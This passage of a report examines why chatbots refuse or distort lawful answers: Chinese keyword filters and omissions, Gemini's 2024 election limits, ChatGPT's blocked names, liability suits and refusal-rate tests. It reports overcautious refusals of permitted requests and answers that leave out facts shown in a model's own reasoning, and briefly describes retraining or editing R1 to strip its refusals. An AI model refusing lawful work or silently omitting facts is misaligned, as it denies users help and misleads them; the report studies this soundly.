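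Chinese law probably does not forbid naming the president, but the filters seem to react to words regardless of what the text says about them. Ablove and colleagues found that every question blocked at the input stage contained a word or combination of words that triggered the filter on its own. Such a filter treats a pupil's homework, a compliment and an insult the same way if all three contain the president's name. The Chinese standard encourages such filters by requiring a long keyword list.

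Output filters probably catch more lawful text than input filters do, because answers are longer than questions. A user who asks about modern Chinese history may not mention any sensitive name, but a good answer will contain several. Filters are therefore more likely to remove fuller answers. The developer can't fix this by improving the model, since an accurate answer to a question about who leads China has to include the name.

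Web searches may make blocking more likely by bringing in foreign news reports. DeepSeek answered 88 percent of questions when it skipped the search but only 22 percent when it completed one. But it may have searched mainly for questions about recent political events, which are more sensitive anyway. Baidu's service answered far more often after completing a search, so searching doesn't lead to more blocking on every service.

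English was sometimes the more restricted language. Qwen's input filter blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English but usually let the model answer them in Chinese.

Some services restrict more than the answer to a single question. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that certain questions made Ernie Bot suggest a change of subject and then delete the entire conversation from the user's history, including any earlier answers unrelated to the blocked question.

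### Answers that leave facts out

A model can also give an answer that looks complete but leaves out information. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times why China's foreign minister Qin Gang was dismissed, it said once that he hadn't been dismissed, only moved in a normal rotation of officials. In the other four answers, it cited the official announcement and reports of an affair.

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) tried to count both refusals and omissions. They asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in each official language of the United Nations that the model supported. To detect omissions, they had another model check whether each description mentioned crimes, human rights violations or contributions to development. They counted an omission when a model left out such a fact about a person and at least 80 percent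 of the models mentioned it.

About 3 percent of more than 156,000 answers were refusals, and they followed a national pattern. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when the question was about someone from China. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often when it was about someone born in Russia, and were especially likely to refuse in Russian. YandexGPT answered a question in Russian about Hunter Biden, the former US president's son, with a search link and a statement that the internet had many sites on the subject.

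Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries, so a political figure's home country may matter to developers outside China too.

Baidu's model, Wenxiaoyan, behaved differently from DeepSeek and Qwen. It seldom refused to describe Chinese figures but omitted widely reported facts about them more often than most models did. If these results are right, ranking Chinese models by refusals would make Baidu's look open. But the evidence about omissions is thin. In English, only 9 of the 57 people born in China had an accusation or a credit concerning crimes that enough models agreed on to test for omissions. Wenxiaoyan also gives shorter answers, which leave out more facts of every kind. And because most of the 14 models are Western, the facts that "most models mention" are largely those that Western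 models mention.

Counting refusals has a weakness here too, because some models declined on the grounds that they had no information about the person. Noels and colleagues suggest that even these refusals could reflect extra caution about certain people, since a model can always make something up, but the models may equally have lacked the information.

Chinese models sometimes answer with the Chinese government's position, even when the question is about another country. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, describes a test of four Chinese models with the same 40 questions about 36 countries and, separately, Taiwan. The author asked Kimi how Australia views the international order. Kimi's answer began with Australia but soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and China's hopes for cooperation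 between the two countries.

In English, content about China replaced a substantial part of the answer in 551 of 5,760 cases, or just under 10 percent. On the ten most sensitive topics, the share was 24 percent in English and 59 percent in Mandarin. For GLM-5, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, the share on those topics was 8 percent in English and 62 percent in Mandarin. For Qwen, it was about 14 percent in both languages.

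CEIAS concludes that the topic triggers this behaviour regardless of the country. This seems to conflict with the experiment on city names, but the CEIAS test didn't include China. Its results show that Kimi treats Australia much like Estonia, but not whether it treats either country like China.

The Interim Measures do not require an answer about Australia to include a statement of Chinese foreign policy. A model might include one because its developer, out of caution about the law, trained it to give the official line whenever words such as "sovereignty" or "human rights" appear, and the training applied more widely than intended.

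Taiwan is different, because officials would probably regard calling it a country as undermining national unity. A model that corrects a user who calls it a country may simply be complying with the law. Compliance less easily explains why Qwen, when asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, opened by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

The CEIAS study asked each question only once per language and used another AI model, Claude, to score the answers. It included no US models for comparison. The questions went through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to models run by various companies, some of which may add their own instructions. The repeated official slogans make ordinary error an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

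DeepSeek's R1 model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which can reveal what the answer omits. According to CEIAS, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* compared R1's reasoning with its final answers and found sensitive facts in the reasoning that the answers left out or reworded. Gaps in the training data can't explain these differences, because the facts were already in the reasoning.

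### What open-weight models carry abroad

Chinese chatbot websites apply the same filters to users outside China as to other users. Ablove and colleagues connected to the five services from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025 and found no difference in how the blocking worked. Downloading an open-weight model avoids those filters but not the restrictions the model learned in training. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* warns that companies could pass these restrictions on in their own products without users knowing.

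In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) looked for such restrictions in Japan, where they counted 19 models that six companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek by July 2025. They tested four of these models, all based on Qwen, alongside 17 Chinese models and four versions of Meta's Llama. Their 300 questions came from a practice set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published to help developers prepare for the safety tests. The questions were about overthrowing the state, national security and national unity.

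The Chinese models refused or hedged on 40.7 percent of the questions, the Japanese models on 11.7 percent and Llama on 5.8 percent. The Japanese average is misleading because two of the four models never refused or hedged, while the other two did so on 11 percent and 35.7 percent of the questions.

Even the highest of these rates doesn't prove that the model inherited its refusals from China. Developers elsewhere might also want a model to refuse one of the questions, which asked how to use false information to stir up support for Uyghur independence. One version of Llama 2 refused or hedged on 21.3 percent of the questions, more than three of the four Japanese models did.

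The content of the answers is more convincing. One Japanese model replied that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China and that the Chinese constitution requires all citizens to protect national unity. Another called the Uyghur independence movement illegal under Chinese and international law. A Japanese company has little reason to train a model to give Japanese customers such answers.

Ito and Takaguchi didn't disclose which Japanese models they tested, so readers can't compare each one with the version of Qwen it came from. The Qwen models in their test refused or hedged between 30 and 67 percent of the time. The Japanese model that did so 35.7 percent of the time might therefore refuse or hedge about as often as the Qwen model it came from, or only about half as often. The three companies that made the four Japanese models trained all of them further on Japanese text, so that step alone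 doesn't explain why two models lost the refusals and two kept them.

The researchers also asked all their questions in Chinese. The Japanese models may behave differently in Japanese, the language most of their users write in.

An inherited refusal only partly fits the definition of over-compliance. The Interim Measures don't bind a Japanese company that offers no service to the public in mainland China, so its model restricts more than those rules require of the company. But the company wasn't trying to avoid trouble with Chinese officials, and it may not know the restriction exists. If fear of the law influenced the model, it did so earlier, at Alibaba.

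Restrictions don't always carry over when one model is used to train another. DeepSeek made several smaller models by distillation, which means training them on the answers of a larger model, in this case R1. R1 restricts political answers even when people run it on their own computers, according to CEIAS's summary of earlier work, but *R1dacted* (2025) reports only limited censorship in the distilled models. A small model can copy a refusal only if its training examples include something similar, so a company that distils a model to solve mathematics problems may accidentally leave out most of the political restrictions.

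*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how independent groups deliberately reduced R1's refusals by training it further on factual answers to the questions it used to refuse. The resulting versions could still reason. Other groups edited or compressed the model's weights to remove the parts most closely linked to censorship, and reported that the resulting models answered politically sensitive questions and did nearly as well as before on standard tests.

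Such work takes money and skill, and a company has to know there is something to remove. A Japanese developer that tests its model only in Japanese, on the tasks its customers care about, could easily miss a refusal that appears when someone asks about Taiwan in Chinese.

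## Western developers under election, defamation and liability law

American developers don't have to show a regulator how often their chatbots refuse. The legal pressure on them comes mostly from people who might sue, state attorneys general and foreign governments. Most of these demands can be dated, which helps show why a developer restricted its model, since a restriction adopted before a rule was written may anticipate the rule but can't be a case of obeying it.

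### Google's election limits in 2024

In *How we're approaching the 2024 U.S. elections* (December 2023), Google announced that from early 2024 its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, and an experimental AI search feature would answer only some types of election question. Google said the reason was "an abundance of caution on such an important topic".

India's government intervened before the limits had fully taken effect. On 1 March 2024, its technology ministry issued an advisory that many people saw as a reaction to Gemini's answer to a question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2024). IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* (2024) explains that companies needed explicit permission to offer "untested" or unreliable models on the "Indian Internet", had to keep AI from threatening the integrity of elections, and had 15 days to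 report what they had done.

The advisory did not define "untested" or "Indian Internet". It warned of criminal penalties, although advisories are not binding under Indian law. A minister then said on X that the advisory covered only large platforms.

On 12 March, Google's India team published *Supporting the 2024 Indian General Election* (2024), which gave the same "abundance of caution" as the reason for restricting Gemini's election answers. Three days later the ministry replaced its advisory. The new version dropped the permission and reporting requirements, kept the ban on threats to elections, and warned that users as well as platforms could face prosecution. According to Mondaq's *AI in the Spotlight*, the ministry reportedly sent it to eight of the largest platforms, including Google.

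Google had announced the policy more than two months before the Indian government's first advisory. It also applied the limits worldwide, according to a news report kept in the AI Incident Database. The advisory therefore can't explain why the policy existed, although the timing of Google's post makes it look like a response. The advisory may have affected how quickly or strictly Google applied the limits in India, where the company was already in trouble over Gemini, but that is an inference.

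As IAPP describes them, neither advisory required chatbots to stop answering election questions, and neither did US law. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues point out that political speech is at the core of what the First Amendment protects. An American law against telling people who is running for president would be very hard to defend in court.

Google's election limits stopped Gemini from answering even ordinary prompts such as "who is Donald Trump" and "tell me about President Biden". When a journalist asked for interesting facts about the 2024 presidential election, it suggested Google Search, as Engadget's *Google's Gemini will steer clear of election talk* (2024) reported. In July 2024 it also declined to discuss the attempted assassination of Trump, and a Google spokesperson told Fox News Digital that Gemini was "responding as intended" (Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer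 questions about Trump assassination attempt* (2024)). That question was about a crime and a news event, but the limits applied because the victim was also a candidate.

The inconvenience to each user was small because Gemini supplied a link to Google Search, but users who wanted an explanation or a summary had to put one together from the search results.

Later in 2024 Google extended the limits to its AI search summaries and other products, and gave a fuller reason: "this new technology can make mistakes as it learns or as news breaks". Engadget suggested that the reason was Google's embarrassment in February 2024, when Gemini produced pictures of Nazis and America's Founding Fathers as people of colour and Google stopped it from generating images of people. Both that episode and the Indian advisory came after the December announcement, so Google's own explanation fits the dates better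 than either alternative, although a company worried about errors may also be worried about legal liability for them.

ChatGPT gave Engadget's journalist a long list of facts in response to the same prompt. OpenAI also had election rules, but mostly to prevent deception. For example, it banned applications that discouraged people from voting and chatbots that pretended to be candidates. Both companies operated under the same American law, but OpenAI did not over-comply. The comparison is less direct for India, because OpenAI was not on the reported list of companies that received the revised advisory.

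### Election answers in 2026

Gemini still avoided politics, among other subjects, in March 2025, according to Android Authority's *Censorship* (2025). Google has since reversed that policy. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI Election Policy*, compared the major providers before the November 2026 US midterms and found that Google now allowed answers to election questions. Richardson (2026), in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, promised information on polling places, registration deadlines and live results in Gemini and Google's AI search products.

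Other developers made similar changes. ChatGPT now includes voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with election officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic promises "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses" on political topics. Prem and Kshirsagar suggest that companies have become more comfortable because they think they know how to make a model neutral. The two don't mention any change in the law, which is some evidence that the law had little to do with the earlier limits.

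Google's search products remained more restrictive than Gemini. Around 2 February 2026, Google's AI summaries began to disappear from election questions while the nonprofit States United was testing them. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that the average answer shrank from about 225 words to a nine-word line above a list of links. Spot checks suggested that other topics still got written summaries on the same days. No known rule required the change. The researchers asked Google's AI for the reason and got an answer that mentioned accuracy and revenue, but a model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence.

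In late October 2026, Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-style version of its search engine, gave no answer when asked who won the 2020 presidential election. It directed users to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission instead, while Google's Gemini chatbot identified Joe Biden as the winner, as TheWrap's *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (2026) reported. Eleven days earlier, Donald Trump, who still disputes the result, had boasted about his influence over Google at a rally.

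That probably wasn't over-compliance with official displeasure, though it looks like it. IBTimes UK's *Trump Boasted Google 'Kisses My Ass'*, which summarises tests by Ars Technica, reports that AI Mode also gave only links for the 2012 and 2024 elections, and that repeating a question sometimes produced the right answer. Google called it a technical problem and said it was working on a fix. It is harder to explain why AI Mode answered more directly when the testers connected through Taiwan, Russia, France or Canada. Google may have had a stricter setting for the United States, but nothing links that setting to Trump.

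The case for caution is stronger than these examples suggest. In October 2026 researchers for a democracy nonprofit put real voters' questions to seven chatbots, and 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Errors in 5.9 percent could have led someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated a third of the time, and one gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers used its API for part of the work, but the researchers said the website gave comparable results.

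States United, by contrast, found no factual errors in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in January and February, though it asked about only three states. Even so, some of the lawful answers that Gemini withheld in 2024 would have been false, and a voter who is given the wrong deadline is worse off than one who has to click on a link.

### Names that ChatGPT would not write

Defamation law gives a developer a more direct reason to restrict its model. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error whenever it was about to write certain names. The names included Brian Hood (an Australian mayor), Jonathan Turley (an American law professor) and David Mayer, a name that many people share.

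Hood and Turley had both complained publicly in 2023. ChatGPT had described Hood as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose, and it had invented a sexual harassment allegation against Turley. Hood threatened to sue for defamation but dropped the plan in early 2024, and Turley did not sue.

OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake, and ChatGPT soon began writing it again. The company didn't explain the other names in the same way. Their link to the complaints is therefore an inference, but a fairly strong one, because so few names were blocked and several belonged to people who had objected to what ChatGPT said about them.

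No defamation law forbids a chatbot from mentioning someone, and in the United States even some false statements about public officials are protected. FIRE quotes the Supreme Court's reasoning in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that free debate needs "breathing space" because people will inevitably get things wrong. Blocking a name stops true statements as well as false ones. The block on Hood's name kept ChatGPT from repeating the error about him, but also from saying that he was the whistleblower, which was the correction he wanted. It also kept ChatGPT from naming anyone else called the same thing.

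OpenAI also gave up almost nothing by imposing the block, because very few people ask a chatbot about the mayor of an Australian shire. The expected-sanction calculation predicts a blanket refusal in such cases.

A later case suggests that OpenAI may not have needed such blunt protection in the United States. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued the company after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and Australian law is more favourable than American law to people who sue for defamation.

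### Professional advice and New York's S7263

In April 2025, New York state senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced *New York Senate Bill S07263*. It would have barred chatbots from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The professions covered included law, medicine, pharmacy and engineering.

Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, defended her chatbot bill with the example of someone who poses as a doctor and gives advice that makes a patient sick. That person would be committing a crime, and Gonzalez wants the same standard for chatbots. But the bill's original wording also covered chatbots that never claimed to be doctors.

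Critics attacked the New York bill for that reason. In Reason's *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that nobody would demand that libraries remove their books on law or mental health. Mondaq's *New York Moves To Curb "AI Impersonation" Of Licensed Professionals* notes that courts would have had to decide what "substantive" advice means.

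The library comparison slightly overstates the problem. The bill covered only what an unlicensed person may not do, and anyone may explain generally how eviction works. The difficulty starts when a tenant pastes in a lease and asks what to do next. A developer that can't reliably tell the two kinds of question apart has a reason to refuse both, and under the original bill any user who suffered harm could have sued.

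In May 2026 Gonzalez's bill changed substantially, as New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) shows:

| | As introduced, April 2025 | As amended, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot may not do | Give substantive advice that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it | Impersonate a licensed professional in a way that would be unlicensed practice if a person did it |
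| Who can sue | Anyone harmed | The attorney general |
| What the company may have to pay | Actual damages, plus legal fees if the violation was wilful | Up to $15,000 a day |
| Is telling users that it is a chatbot a defence? | No | No |
| Exception for users who deliberately get round the safeguards | None | Yes |

The new version leaves much more room for a useful answer. A chatbot can discuss the tenant's lease as long as it doesn't pose as a lawyer. Training a model never to claim a licence is far easier than training it to recognise where legal information becomes legal advice. The daily penalty is high, but the developer can avoid it easily and with almost no loss to users.

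S7263 went to the Senate's Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 without having passed, the last action listed in LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). In August Gonzalez introduced a successor, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which keeps the narrower wording and adds teachers. A similar bill in Virginia never got out of committee, according to Dechert's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* (2026). S7263 therefore did not require any chatbot to refuse medical or legal questions in 2025 or early 2026, though developers whose chatbots refused them may have been thinking about bills like it.

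A written policy can be a misleading guide to what a model does. In October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies barred people from using its services to provide tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Some news outlets took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering such questions, but OpenAI said the model's behaviour hadn't changed. Such a policy limits what customers may build and helps the company in a lawsuit, but it can leave the answers ordinary users get unchanged.

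Claimants can also sue under existing law. A US insurance company is demanding more than $10 million over ChatGPT's part in a legal dispute, according to Mondaq's *Generative AI Not Immune From Potential Legal Action*. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT engaged in unauthorised practice of law by convincing a user that a settled claim could be reopened and helping to prepare the court papers. It says it spent $300,000 on legal fees as a result. A win for the insurer would put much the same pressure on developers as the first version of S7263.

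### Therapy chatbots and California's SB 243

Dechert reports that Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee already restrict AI from providing mental and behavioural health services, while bills in Vermont, New Jersey, Washington and Colorado dealt with chatbots that claim mental health credentials. The two versions of S7263 differ in the same way. Developers can easily follow a ban on claiming to be a therapist, but a ban on providing therapy requires them to decide whether comforting someone after a divorce counts.

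California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations, but not customer service bots or ordinary voice assistants. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, its main duties include disclosing that the chatbot is an AI if a user might think otherwise. For users under 18, the chatbot must also give a reminder every three hours, and the company must take reasonable measures to prevent certain explicit content.

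The law also requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as directing them to a crisis line. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh predict that developers will go well beyond this requirement, because any conversation later connected to a death could bring a lawsuit. A cautious company will have its chatbot recommend 988, the US crisis line, even when the user hasn't mentioned suicide, or will have it end the conversation.

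A chatbot that gives a crisis line number to a user who describes suicidal thoughts is complying with SB 243. If it gives the number to someone who is only sad about a breakup, and won't talk about the breakup, it is over-complying by deflecting a lawful request. Miers and Yeh argue that this can do harm, because people who already know about the crisis line may feel ashamed or dismissed and stop talking.

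Miers and Yeh's evidence concerns what users would lose. In one study of more than 1,000 users of the companion app Replika, 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide. In another, 13 percent of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and more than 92 percent of those found it helpful. Both results are self-reported, and neither shows how the same people would have done without the chatbot. Miers and Yeh also give no count of crisis-line messages before and after any law, so their claim about developers is a prediction.

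### Minors and companion chatbots

In November 2025, Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, banned minors from open-ended chat, according to Frances (2026) in *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*. This was the clearest restriction that went beyond any statute.

SB 243 didn't require this. It was not yet in force, and its rules for minors, such as a reminder every three hours, only make sense if minors can use companion chatbots. California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have banned companion chatbots except under certain conditions, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

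Character.AI was still under heavy legal pressure. The mother of a 14-year-old in Florida had sued it over her son's suicide, and the Federal Trade Commission had ordered it to hand over information about its effects on children. Joe Pierre, a psychiatrist interviewed by Frances, presents the ban as a response to lawsuits, a Senate hearing and new legislation. Pierre is an outsider, but the order of events supports his explanation better than it supports a similar explanation for Gemini's election limits. Concern for children could have led the company to the same decision.

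The ban took away lawful uses along with dangerous ones. It removed the feature for both a 17-year-old who wanted to improvise a detective story and a child whom a chatbot was drawing into a sexual conversation. A company that has already failed to separate these uses may find it safer to remove the feature, and many parents would agree.

The law has since moved closer to what the company did. On 28 October 2026, New York's governor signed a law forbidding a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). From January, the attorney general can seek damages or have a chatbot shut down. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) lists simulated emotions, flattery and personal opinions among the forbidden features.

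Even this law only restricts the features minors can use, so Character.AI's ban on minors goes further than the law requires. Brinsa, a consultant, believes the law can apply to general-purpose assistants and requires companies to give every user the child's version until they establish that the user is an adult. If so, adults who don't prove their age will get a more limited chatbot because companies are complying with the law, not because they are being too cautious.

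### The lawsuits and the mushroom book

Lawsuits may end up affecting chatbots more than any of these statutes do. By September 2026, a tracker cited by FIRE had listed nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers in the United States. In one, a Florida pastor blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a pulmonary embolism.

A San Francisco court has combined twelve of the suits against OpenAI. The motion that led to this covered eight of them, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Five of the eight were wrongful death claims, and four of those accused OpenAI of violating California's law against aiding or encouraging suicide. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued the company on 14 October 2026, each in their own state's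 courts. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children to serious risks.

FIRE's argument against broad liability starts with *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a case brought by two mushroom enthusiasts. In 1988 they picked and ate mushrooms that a published encyclopedia had led them to think were safe, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, but a federal appeals court ruled against them. The court reasoned that product liability law is meant for physical things, so it covers a book's paper and binding but not the ideas in it. The court also worried that people might not dare to write other practical books, such as guides to cutting trees or keeping bees, if a reader's injury could ruin them.

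Courts have applied similar reasoning to games. When a mother sued the maker of Dungeons & Dragons over her son's suicide, an appeals court upheld the dismissal because the alleged harm came from the ideas in the stories. FIRE sees the chatbot suits as the same theory applied to a new medium. If the suits succeed, FIRE expects developers to cut the everyday help that users value most, such as advice on which chemicals to clean a bathroom with or whether a tooth has a cavity. This help is lawful but could hurt someone if it is wrong.

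In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the developer was careless, so a developer can protect itself by testing its model thoroughly. Strict product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness, so a developer that has already taken every reasonable precaution may be able to lower its risk further only by having its model answer fewer questions. FIRE says that the suits often rely most heavily on strict product liability.

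The *Winter* argument is much stronger in some of these cases than in others. A chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom does roughly what the encyclopedia did. But no book can talk to a teenager about suicide for months and adjust each reply to that teenager, as a chatbot can, and a chatbot's developer can change its behaviour for everyone overnight. FIRE itself accepts that the First Amendment may not protect a companion or an agent in the same way as a source of information. Most of the death cases in San Francisco involve this kind of prolonged, personalised conversation, while the pastor's suit is close to *Winter*.

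Courts may not accept that a chatbot's output is speech. In the Florida case against Character.AI, Judge Anne Conway wrote in May 2025 that, at that stage of the litigation, she was "not prepared to hold" that it was. But she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues stress that this is one district court's decision and doesn't bind other courts.

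Nor has anyone shown that chatbots answer fewer questions about cleaning products or toothache since the suits began.

### Suits about too little caution

Frances, a psychiatrist, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that only lawsuits are likely to control AI companies, because the companies have spent fortunes to avoid regulation. He compares them with tobacco and drug companies, which also seemed too powerful to control until they began to lose in court. In the month before his article, Meta lost two jury cases over its social networks, one about addiction and one about failing to protect users from predators.

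On this view, fear of lawsuits makes developers take responsibility for harm that would otherwise fall on users and their families, which is what liability is supposed to do, and nobody loses valuable speech when a chatbot stops encouraging suicide. The families' complaints allege that safeguards were too weak. One suit filed in October 2026 concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly led him, unprompted, into conversations about life as suffering and death as freedom (IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026)).

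OpenAI contests these allegations. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, the company blamed his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026).

The two sides are partly arguing about different answers. FIRE is worried about the answer on bathroom cleaner, while the families are talking about the suicide conversations. A developer that could perfectly distinguish harmless conversations from dangerous ones would satisfy both sides, but in practice it will restrict some harmless ones to catch the dangerous ones.

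Refusing more requests wouldn't protect developers from every lawsuit, either. In Canada, the parents of two girls caught up in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are suing OpenAI, alleging that it knew the shooter had discussed gun violence and didn't tell the police. The company had already suspended the shooter's account. A developer that fears such claims has a reason to report more of its users. Miers and Yeh warn that people speak candidly to chatbots partly because the companies generally don't call the police, so more reporting could discourage users' lawful speech.

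The attorneys general are also suing OpenAI over its marketing. The company could reduce that part of its risk by promising less in its advertisements, without changing its models' answers.

Some developers have allegedly restricted less than the law requires. In early 2026 California's attorney general ordered Elon Musk's company xAI to stop the creation and distribution of sexualised deepfakes with its chatbot Grok, according to Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026). A class action alleges that xAI launched Grok with minimal safeguards, advertised a "spicy" mode, and continued to allow abusive images for paying customers. If the allegations are true, xAI could make money by permitting the images, whereas Google had nothing comparable to gain in 2024 from letting Gemini say who Donald Trump was.

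## How often chatbots refuse lawful controversial speech

Chatbots became less cautious about controversial political opinions between January 2024 and September 2025, according to the longest series of tests. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, ran the tests in three rounds. Legal pressure on Western developers grew over the same period, which suggests that this pressure did not cause most refusals.

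### The first test, January 2024

*Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024) reviewed the written policies of six chatbots and sent each the same 28 prompts. Ten prompts asked what arguments people make for a controversial position. The other 18 asked for a Facebook post defending one, on topics such as abortion, systemic racism and whether COVID-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory. The researchers wrote the prompts to avoid illegal content and anything that might make a company liable.

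The results exclude one chatbot, Cohere's Coral, because it often argued the opposite of what the prompt requested. The other five refused 41 percent of the prompts on average. Almost all the refusals were of requests to write Facebook posts. Claude explained the arguments every time it was asked but refused to write any of the 18 posts.

The scoring was lenient. When asked why some people oppose transgender women's participation in women's tournaments, Inflection's chatbot Pi used 55 words to give their reasons and 92 arguing that they were wrong, and this counted as an answer.

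Many refusals were one-sided. Four of the five chatbots wrote a post in favour of letting transgender women compete in women's tournaments, but none would write one against it. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 69 percent of Americans said transgender athletes should play only on teams that match their birth gender. On abortion, four chatbots wrote a post opposing a ban and none wrote one supporting a ban. US law protects both sides of these debates equally, so a company's own views or worries about bad publicity explain the pattern better than fear of the law does.

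Some refusals may have gone beyond company policy. OpenAI's tool for checking whether text complies with its rules flagged one of the 28 prompts, but ChatGPT refused eight.

### The two tests in 2025

Calvet-Bademunt (2025) reported in April that chatbots answered 74 percent of the prompts, up from 51 percent a year earlier. The 51 percent equals the 2024 average for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so the comparison probably covers those three chatbots. DeepSeek answered all the general prompts, but on subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen it only repeated the Chinese Communist Party's position.

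For the October 2025 report, The Future of Free Speech tested models from eight developers with 64 prompts each. Of these prompts, 24 asked for arguments and 40 asked for Facebook posts. New topics included the war in Ukraine and Marine Le Pen's exclusion from the French presidential election. A reply counted as a refusal if the model declined or contradicted the request. The table gives the share of prompts that each developer's model answered.

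| Developer | All prompts, 2024 | Arguments, 2025 | Facebook posts, 2025 | All prompts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | – | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Meta | – | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral AI | – | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Google | 46% | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| OpenAI | 71% | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | – | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 36% | 100% | 58% | 73% |
| Alibaba | – | 75% | 40% | 53% |
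| AI21 Labs | 93% | – | – | – |
| Inflection | 46% | – | – | – |

On average, chatbots from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fulfilled 51 percent of requests in January 2024 and 81 percent in 2025. Most of the increase came from requests for Facebook posts. The share Claude wrote rose from zero to 58 percent, and Gemini's rose from 33 to 85 percent.

Differences between the two tests could explain some of the change. In 2024 the researchers used the companies' free chatbots. In 2025 they used APIs and, where a company sold subscriptions, chose the default model for paying customers. They also tried 12 prompts per model by hand in the chat interfaces and found no significant difference, but a sample that small would reveal only a large difference. The list of topics had also changed, and the researchers sent each prompt only once. Claude's and Gemini's gains are still far too large to be due to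 chance. OpenAI's rise from 71 to 80 percent could easily be due to chance, because the researchers used only 28 prompts in one year and 64 in the other.

Only the two Chinese models refused any of the requests for arguments, and all of those refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as the treatment of Uyghurs or Xi Jinping's consolidation of power. The law is a plausible explanation for those refusals, but a much weaker one for the differences among the five American developers, which are subject to the same domestic law and whose models answered between 73 and 100 percent of the prompts.

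### What a human-rights standard can show

The Future of Free Speech judges companies' policies by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information and ideas. A government may restrict that freedom only through a clear law, for a recognised purpose such as public order or other people's reputations, and only as far as the purpose requires. Article 20(2) requires governments to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence.

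The treaty doesn't bind companies, so the researchers treated each company's published policy as if it were a law and asked whether it was clear, named a legitimate purpose and went no further than necessary. In 2024 all six companies failed this test. In 2025 xAI had no hate-speech policy. Of the other seven companies, only Mistral AI listed precisely which groups its policy protected, and none explained what legitimate purpose its policy served.

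Companies with clearer rules did not have models that answered more prompts. Anthropic earned 7 of 16 points for its terms and policies, more than any company except xAI, yet Claude answered fewer prompts than any other model from outside China. Meta earned only 3 points, but its Llama 4 answered 95 percent. In the report's overall ranking of "free-speech culture," answers to the prompts count for only 16 of 66 points, so Mistral AI came sixth even though its model tied for second in the test.

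Researchers can apply the same human-rights standard to companies from any country. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama decided against using domestic law because they would have had to compare each policy with every country's hate-speech rules, and because companies usually write one policy for all their users.

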